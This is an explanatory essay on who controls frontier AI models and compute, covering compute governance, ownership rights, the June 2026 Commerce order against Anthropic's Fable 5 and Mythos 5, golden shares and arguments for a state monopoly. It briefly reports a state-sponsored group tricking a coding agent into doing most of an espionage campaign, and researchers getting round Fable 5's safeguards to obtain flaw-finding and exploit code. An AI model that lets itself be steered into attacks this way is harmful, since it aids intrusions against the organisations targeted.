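# State, Public and Private Control of Frontier AI Systems and Compute

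## Frontier models, compute, and the meaning of state, public and private

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, using computing power that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Since about 2024, officials, researchers and some of the companies themselves have argued over whether this arrangement should continue. Under state control, a government would direct the most capable models and might be the only body allowed to build them. Under public control, a public body would own all or part of them on behalf of the population. Under private control, companies would keep making their own decisions within the law.

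The argument has grown sharper as the models have become useful for attack and defence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into doing most of the work of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

Control over a frontier model can mean control over the hardware used to train and run it, the file that stores it, or users' access to it. Companies train and run these models on specialised chips, tens of thousands at a time, in data centres with heavy power supply, cooling and fast connections between machines. The chips and data centres together are usually called compute. During training, the chips process a very large body of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called weights. The weights are stored as a file, and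 anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Most users instead send requests over the internet to a data centre where a copy is running, so the firm that runs it can charge for access, refuse certain requests or cut a customer off.

### Why compute is the easiest layer to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, was the first full statement of the case for governing AI through compute. It argued that compute has four properties that make it well suited to this purpose.

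Outsiders can detect it. When the paper appeared, an AI supercomputer drew up to dozens of megawatts of power. The largest site can now draw more than a thousand, which makes it much harder to hide. Epoch AI, a research group with no legal power to demand information, found the sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. When it lacks better evidence, it infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or the ground. It estimates that about 80% of these inferred figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

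A holder of compute can also shut others out. Whoever has the chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user is occupying. Ideas and files are harder to restrict, because a published algorithm can be copied for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their published speed to learn roughly what a cluster can do, but has no comparable way to measure a team of researchers.

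Finally, few firms supply compute. Sastry and colleagues found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. They also found that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Those shares date from the early 2020s, and Google now relies mostly on chips of its own design. Supply is still concentrated, though. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

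Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to a model and against the finished model. The ratings are judgements, but those for compute differ clearly from the rest.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| A holder can shut others out | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
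| Its quantity is measurable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers provide it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Control over compute has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it, and an owner could build underground. Chips also cross borders illegally. Epoch found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China this way through Malaysia. The most important limit is that training a frontier model takes a vast cluster, but running a single copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Control over compute therefore constrains anyone who wants to build the next model much more than someone who already has the weights of the last one.

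Sastry and colleagues also warned that governing AI through compute could centralise power. The features of compute that help a regulator monitor AI would help a ministry or a firm monopolise it just as much.

### Who holds each layer in late 2026

Private companies hold most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

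The three largest data centres by power in November 2026 were a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon and Anthropic share (about 1,037 megawatts), SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was the largest by computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

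Firms that build frontier models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre processor. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

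Access to a running model is split in a similar way. The large cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as well as to models that anyone may download, so a second firm often stands between the developer and the user and could also cut off access.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, while other developers, now led by Chinese firms, publish theirs. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The lag in hacking ability is longer, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and four to seven according to Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

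Averages somewhat understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in with any of 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, while the best closed models achieved it with about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same result. Even so, a government or company that keeps the best weights secret today should expect models nearly as good to be free to download within a year, as long as someone keeps publishing them.

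Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, whereas the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Capital spending by the largest technology firms is separate and larger, though not all of it goes to AI. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the commentator Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 and gets $720 to $740 billion, of which they spent more than $210 billion between July and September.

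Stanford HAI's regional counts add up to 210 public or part-public AI supercomputers by 2025, including 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. These counts don't measure the machines' size, and private clusters still make up most of the world's large-scale capacity.

China is harder to classify. Its private AI investment was less than a twenty-third of the American figure, but Stanford HAI notes that this probably understates China's total AI investment, because government-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. However, Epoch labels compute as Chinese when a company based in China bought the chips, which does not make them government property. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. For most of the world's people,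 then, this computing power is in foreign as well as private hands.

### State, public, private and common control

Writers on this subject often use "state" and "public" as if they meant the same thing, and a good deal of confusion follows.

State control means that government officials decide how a developer builds and uses a system, whoever owns it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order let officials decide who could use privately owned models, but it gave the American public no ownership of them. A state monopoly goes further by allowing only the government, or one project under it, to build or hold the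 most capable systems.

Public ownership means that a public body holds title on behalf of the population, whether or not ministers direct it. The BBC, for example, is a public corporation under a royal charter. Ministers help choose its chair and set the licence fee, but they do not choose its programmes. An army base also formally belongs to the nation, but the state controls it directly, and officers decide who may enter.

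Under private control, a company's owners, directors and managers make its decisions, within the law. When Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding security holes for general release, it gave the model only to technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, and it chose the recipients itself. A "public company" in the stock-market sense, such as Amazon or Microsoft, is also under private control.

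Common ownership is the least familiar of the four. The people who work with a thing or depend on it decide over it directly, with no officials above them. The standard examples come from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied alpine pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems where the users had made and policed the rules, some of them for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her work to AI and sorts arrangements by whether the right to decide belongs to private owners in a market, a central regulator under the state, or the users collectively in a commons. It also keeps Ostrom's distinction between a commons, which its users govern, and open access, which no one governs. A pasture gets ruined under open access because anyone may graze any number of animals on it. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not put the model under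 common ownership. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI alone decided how to train it and will decide what comes next.

Comparing these arrangements requires a measure of how far the controllers must answer for what they do. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) gives the usual definition of accountability, which has three conditions. Those with power must explain and justify their conduct, some body must be able to question and judge them, and they may face consequences. A company that publishes a safety report meets only the first condition, since there need not be anyone who can punish it for what the report contains.

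The body that judges decision-makers may also be much narrower than the group their decisions affect. A chief executive answers to a board and a minister to a parliament, but the governed here are all the people whose lives the decisions shape, whether or not they can vote. In the case of the June order, Anthropic published a statement, but the government gave no evidence for its concern about the models. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, Woodward and Rogoyski report, without any contractual remedy. Foreign users also had no vote in American elections.

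In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the country's most advanced AI project. The idea then circulated mostly among AI safety researchers, in scenario exercises and in classified discussions. It entered open politics in early 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. In June 2026 an executive order rejected licensing for new models and set up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to show them to the government before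 release. The order against Anthropic came the same month, when President Trump also expressed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories. By July, there were reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares (Kalash 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization, meaning growing government control over AI companies without a transfer of ownership, was already under way in the United States, but that formal nationalization was not close.

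## Ownership and control are separate things

Ownership consists of several rights that different parties can hold, so a government can gain control over a company without buying it. Five of these rights matter for models and compute. The right to income is a claim on whatever an asset earns. The right to decide covers how the asset is used now and what is done with it next. A veto allows its holder to stop a decision but not to make one. The right to exclude allows its holder to keep others away from the asset, and the right to sell allows its holder to transfer it to a new owner.

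A person who owns a bicycle holds all five rights, but shareholders in large companies seldom do. Someone with a few Class C shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, receives dividends and can sell the shares, but has no vote. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and casts about 61 percent of the votes at its shareholder meetings. A party that owns no shares can also hold some of these rights. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. The government would get a share of the income without owning any part of either company.

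### Residual control rights

The right to decide is the hardest of the five to define, because laws and contracts limit what any owner may do. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever has the right to make the decisions that contracts leave open. Economists call this right residual control. No contract can cover every event, because the parties cannot foresee everything and a court could not verify some of what they do foresee.

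Suppose an AI developer rents a data centre for three years under a contract that fixes the rent, the number of chips and the hours of service. In the second year, engineers find a better way to cool the building, which leaves room for more chips. The contract does not cover this extra room, so the landlord, as owner, decides what to do with it.

Suppose the developer could earn an extra $100 million from that room, but only if it first spent $60 million rewriting its software for this building. The room is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the developer has spent the money, it has to bargain with a landlord who can refuse. If they split the $100 million evenly, the developer gets $50 million and ends up $10 million worse off. The developer expects this and does not start, although the work would have left the two of them $40 million better off in total. A developer that owned the building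 would keep the whole $100 million and go ahead.

If the developer owned the building instead, the landlord would hesitate to spend money on, say, a better power supply, since the developer could capture the gain. Grossman and Hart concluded that the party whose investment matters more to the joint result should own the asset.

Hart and John Moore extended the theory to groups of people and many assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They defined ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset, and found that this right alone gives the owner power over people. An engineer whose skills are worth little without a particular computing cluster has good reason to please whoever can lock her out of it, whatever her contract requires. Frontier developers are on both sides of this relationship, because they depend on the companies that rent them chips, and their customers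 depend on them for access to the weights.

The theory describes private parties who bargain under fixed law. A government can change or reinterpret the law, and so take decisions away from an owner who has sold nothing. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of the companies that rent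 computing capacity to Anthropic, and is also a major investor in it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off both models within hours.

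The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials had told the company about the bypass but that the letter contained no specific details.

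Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department may set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, it may tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department sends these notices, known as "is informed" letters, privately and without the public consultation that usually precedes a general rule. It had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

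Using such a letter against a running model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also never treated remote access as an export, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The order also applied to Canadians as well as Russians, although the military-intelligence provision concerns a defined set of countries.

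The department's most likely defence is that access can leak the technology. A rival can send a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Skilled engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable code, yet the regulations do not count sharing the machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had suggested a different argument, that some of a model's answers might count as controlled information if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. However, Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole rather than particular types of answer.

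Others challenged the order while it was in force. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the 2018 act required, and what criteria it would use to lift the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

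The department withdrew the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 listed American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to quickly reporting serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. In addition, it promised to set aside staff and computing power for joint research and to work with other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

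It is hard to tell how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. If those tests are right, the shutdown kept little from attackers. But Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not explain the phrase. On the day of that letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had asked OpenAI for this limit.

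During those eighteen days, Anthropic's shareholders kept their shares and the company kept its weights. The government took no revenue and did not tell Anthropic's engineers what to build next. The government held only the right to exclude, but it could use that right to bargain, like the landlord in the example. Anthropic negotiated with officials every day and ended up with new duties towards them that outlast the order.

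### Golden shares

A government can also have a veto written into a company's charter through a golden share, a small or symbolic stake that lets its holder block certain decisions. European governments have often held golden shares, but American ones rarely have. According to Paoli (2025), the White House made one a condition of approving Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion purchase of U.S. Steel, which closed in June 2025. U.S. Steel issued the government a single share of a special class, S&P Global reported, while Nippon Steel took the ordinary shares and therefore the profits.

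U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, or close factories, Fortune (2025) reported. The government can also block cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest, and it appoints one director. While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee, Spotlight PA (2025) found. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president.

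The veto first had an effect three months after the sale, though no one formally used it. U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, then reversed the decision. The White House told reporters that the president's threat to use the golden share had stopped the plan, according to TTNews. Two months later, *Letter of November 20, 2025* (Trump, 2025) authorised an under secretary of commerce to exercise the veto and put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board.

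Chinese officials use a similar device, the special management share, mainly to oversee online media. The stake is typically 1 percent and usually in the subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licences, so foreign investors in the parent may barely notice it. In 2020 a firm under the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator controls, bought 1 percent of the operating company behind the social network Weibo. The firm gained one of three board seats and a veto over certain content decisions. In 2021 another firm under the same fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. A unit of Alibaba sold a similar stake in 2023.

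A 1 percent stake gives the state a trivial share of the profits, so its purpose must be control. It is hard to tell how much control the shares add. Chinese regulators can already fine a company, remove its apps or close its services, and a company that fears them might obey just as readily without a state director on its board. But the director hears about plans before managers carry them out, and an outside regulator may not. Officials designed these shares for news and video companies, but they already extend to AI developers, since ByteDance and Alibaba both build leading Chinese AI models.

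### Laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The US government owns the sites, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design and maintain the country's nuclear warheads, but contractors run them and employ nearly all the staff. This arrangement began in 1943, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the wartime bomb project. It continued after the war under the Atomic Energy Commission, which held a legal monopoly on nuclear material. Today a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle runs Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia.

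The Energy Department sets each laboratory's mission and budget and reviews its performance every year. The contractor hires the scientists, organises the research and recommends how to meet the government's goals. The department reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee that depends partly on performance, so the contractor has no stake in the value of what the laboratory produces.

The government keeps residual control. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. The Department of Energy cut the fee of the company that ran Los Alamos by tens of millions of dollars, later decided not to extend its contract, and brought in the present partnership in 2018. The old operator had never owned anything there, so no court had to decide whether it had a right to stay.

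The owner still depends on the people who know how to do the work. When the operator of Los Alamos changed, most of the staff stayed, and the University of California has been either the sole operator or a partner since 1943. A government that bought a frontier developer's data centres and weights would probably face the same difficulty. It could dismiss the managers, but it would still need engineers who know how to train the next model, and would have to rely on their account of what was possible and safe.

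### The levers of soft nationalization

The Cairo Review observed that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, as it does in the case of Los Alamos. Soft nationalization tends to happen gradually, as officials grow more worried about security and add more controls.

One reason to expect this course is that seizing or buying a frontier developer would meet fierce opposition from Congress, the courts and investors, since these developers belong to, or depend on, some of the largest companies in the world. A government that mainly wants to keep dangerous capabilities from its rivals can do so with narrower tools. But the obstacles to a takeover are largely political and legal, so they would shrink if officials came to believe that one company was about to build a system that would decide the balance of power. The government might then take over the whole company, or add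 so many controls that formal ownership would hardly matter.

Some government powers mainly give officials information. Officials can require companies to report large training runs, admit inspectors, accept a permanent government liaison or submit to security audits. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most of what has replaced it is voluntary, including the pre-release route in the June 2026 executive order. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that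 the auditors answer to the companies' boards, and that no public authority receives their reports or can impose penalties.

Stronger controls limit what developers may build and who may use it. A government can license training runs, ban lines of research, ration compute, prohibit certain uses, approve customers, classify findings, vet staff, restrict their travel and require a switch that turns off a running model. By December 2026 the United States had used these controls mostly against foreigners. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The June letter let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners could use two models, cut off some of Anthropic's own researchers from them, and in effect worked as an off switch. Officials got an approved list of customers for GPT-5.6 by asking for it. Developers do not, however, need federal permission to train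 a model.

Officials can also influence a company from inside. They can offer contracts and joint research, take seats on the board, insist on approving senior executives or, at the extreme, merge private laboratories into a federal agency. Contracts are by far the most common of these. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in 2026 it cut Anthropic off in a dispute over limits on military use. No federal appointee is publicly known to sit on the board of a frontier developer.

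The government's remaining levers are financial. It can buy shares, cap profits or tax AI companies differently from others. Klaassen (2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies, including 9.9 percent of Intel, in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. These stakes are mainly in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy, not in the companies that build frontier models.

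Much of this is ordinary regulation, and calling it soft nationalisation can mislead. Banks admit inspectors, drug companies need licences and defence contractors vet their staff, yet few people would call those industries nationalised. Residual control is a better place to draw the line. A company subject to a rule published in advance loses only the decisions that the rule covers, but officials who may intervene case by case, without stated criteria, take over some of the decisions the owner would otherwise have made. The June letter was an intervention of this second kind, because no published standard set out what would trigger the order or what would end it. The September accord was not, since the companies can ignore it without a legal penalty. Chip export controls fall somewhere in between, because the technical limits are published but officials grant or refuse exceptions.

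The table shows who holds each right in the cases above.

| Case | Income | Everyday decisions | Veto | Exclusion | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre that a developer rents | Landlord gets rent; developer gets what its models earn | Developer, within the contract | Landlord, on matters the contract leaves open | Landlord, subject to the contract | Landlord |
| Nvidia and AMD chips for China | The companies, with 15 percent promised to the US government | The companies | Commerce Department, through licences | Commerce Department, for Chinese buyers | The companies, if licensed |
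| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June 2026 | Anthropic, though it lost sales during the shutdown | Anthropic | Commerce Department, over foreign access | Commerce Department for foreigners; Anthropic for everyone else | Anthropic, subject to export licences |
| U.S. Steel since June 2025 | Nippon Steel | Nippon Steel's managers | US president, over listed decisions | Nippon Steel | Nippon Steel |
| Weibo's operating company | 99 percent private, 1 percent state fund | Weibo's managers | State fund, over certain content decisions | Weibo, under Chinese censorship law | Each holder, for its own stake |
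| Los Alamos | Contractor earns a fee | Contractor, within the government's plan | Energy Department | Energy Department | Federal government |

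## The case for a state monopoly

The US government can restrict who uses a frontier model, but companies still decide what to build. Advocates of a state monopoly want the government to take over development as well. They make four claims.

1. The most capable AI will give whoever holds it decisive military power.
2. Only a state may rightly hold power of that kind, as with nuclear weapons.
3. Private companies cannot keep their weights safe from foreign states.
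4. Competing laboratories cut corners on safety to keep pace, and a single project could slow down.

Aschenbrenner made all four arguments in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outdo people. He offered the chapter mainly as a forecast, but he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

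Others have since defended parts of the argument. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, proposed in May 2026 that governments treat parts of the AI industry as they treat nuclear weapons and central banks. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published that October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

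These writers differ on the form state control should take. Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government, on the model of the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Baig and Annett would settle for less than full nationalisation. DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, a podcast on their article, asks whether the public sector should at least hold a substantial part of the companies' equity. Ackerman wants the state to seize the companies without paying.

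The claims about military power and who should rightfully hold it support state control over how armies and spies use AI, but they do not show that only the state should build it. The case for a state monopoly also depends on the claims about theft and racing, and on an assumption missing from all four claims, that a government project would be more secure and more careful than the companies it replaced.

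### Would AI decide a war?

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months in superintelligence might decide a military conflict. He imagined systems with superhuman hacking skills, newly designed weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. He wrote that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

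The evidence from 2026 supports a weaker claim. The Cairo Review noted reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It also argued that by keeping Mythos from general release, Anthropic had conceded the central point behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a better tool for an intelligence agency is far from enough to win a war.

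Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. To overcome it, a state with superintelligence would have to find and destroy every hidden submarine and missile, or intercept nearly everything launched in reply. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which sets out the case Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in 2025, describes this as very difficult but lists several technologies that might make it possible.

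Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless oppose an American "AI Manhattan Project". They argue that if a superintelligence could give its owner a monopoly on power, rivals will not wait for one to appear. A state that openly sought dominance should expect other states to sabotage it, first through cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Hendrycks added in a Lawfare interview that a plan to race ahead is not robust, because nobody can count on one country having a substantial lead.

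On this view, a monopoly becomes more dangerous the more truth there is in the claim about decisive power. The sites would be easy to find, but it is less clear that a rival would risk war with a nuclear power by striking one, or that it would spare private laboratories it thought were working for the Pentagon. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will see any close tie between Washington and a laboratory as part of a plan to contain China. A single government project would remove any doubt Beijing still had.

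Another reply is that AI will matter greatly in war but that this does not call for a state monopoly. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank depends on electricity, yet private firms developed and spread it, and the state is still only a customer. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. However, none of these gave its first owner an overwhelming advantage within months. The comparison holds if AI spreads through armies gradually, but not if one project can get so far ahead that the others cannot catch up.

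### Who may hold such a weapon?

Aschenbrenner argued that nobody would let a chief executive command the nuclear arsenal, and that superintelligence would be at least as powerful. He added that elected governments control armies through constitutions, courts and officers who refuse unlawful orders, and that these checks have lasted for centuries, whereas the structures AI companies designed to restrain themselves collapsed at their first test. He probably had in mind November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within days. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

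Ackerman argues more from distrust of the owners than from trust in the state. He objects to a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block any model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads these thresholds as permission for anything smaller. That reading is legally unfair, because a rule about which models to block does not excuse harm done by other models. But he is right that Anthropic was lobbying over how much danger should trigger government intervention.

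Baig and Annett rely on comparing AI with nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy it and which states control everywhere. They add that a few companies may soon run the systems that whole economies depend on, and that the wealth this brings turns into political power unless the public owns some of it.

The journalist Vikram Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that uranium and code are different. Guards can fence a reactor, and inspectors can detect when someone diverts fuel to a weapon. AI consists of code and know-how that thousands of researchers already have and anyone can download from Chinese companies. Khanna also expected bureaucrats, who prize caution, to produce slower and less capable AI. He conceded that the nuclear comparison partly holds for frontier models, and would let the state "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a disaster. He thought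 chips need export controls and testing standards, and the thousands of firms that build applications need competition.

His contrast is strongest for models that are already published. The best closed models sit in a small number of data centres, and their successors will need chips that officials can count, so a government could restrict access to both. But those restrictions would matter only briefly. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, while open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. An American monopoly would stop American companies from publishing their models, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI could continue.

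The claim about rightful holders also leaves open who should build the AI systems. Aschenbrenner argued that civilian uses would survive a government project, and cited Boeing, which developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The example also shows that a state can be the only lawful buyer of a weapon that a private company makes.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

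Congress has created a monopoly of this kind before. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It put nuclear technology under a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. At the start of 1947 the Commission took over the army's wartime plants, laboratories, equipment and personnel.

The Act made the government the sole lawful owner of plutonium and enriched uranium, and of the plants that produced them in quantity. It barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons. It also created a legal category, "restricted data", that covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel to generate power, regardless of who had developed the information. A physicist's own research at a private university could therefore be a state secret from the moment it was done, which is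 why lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

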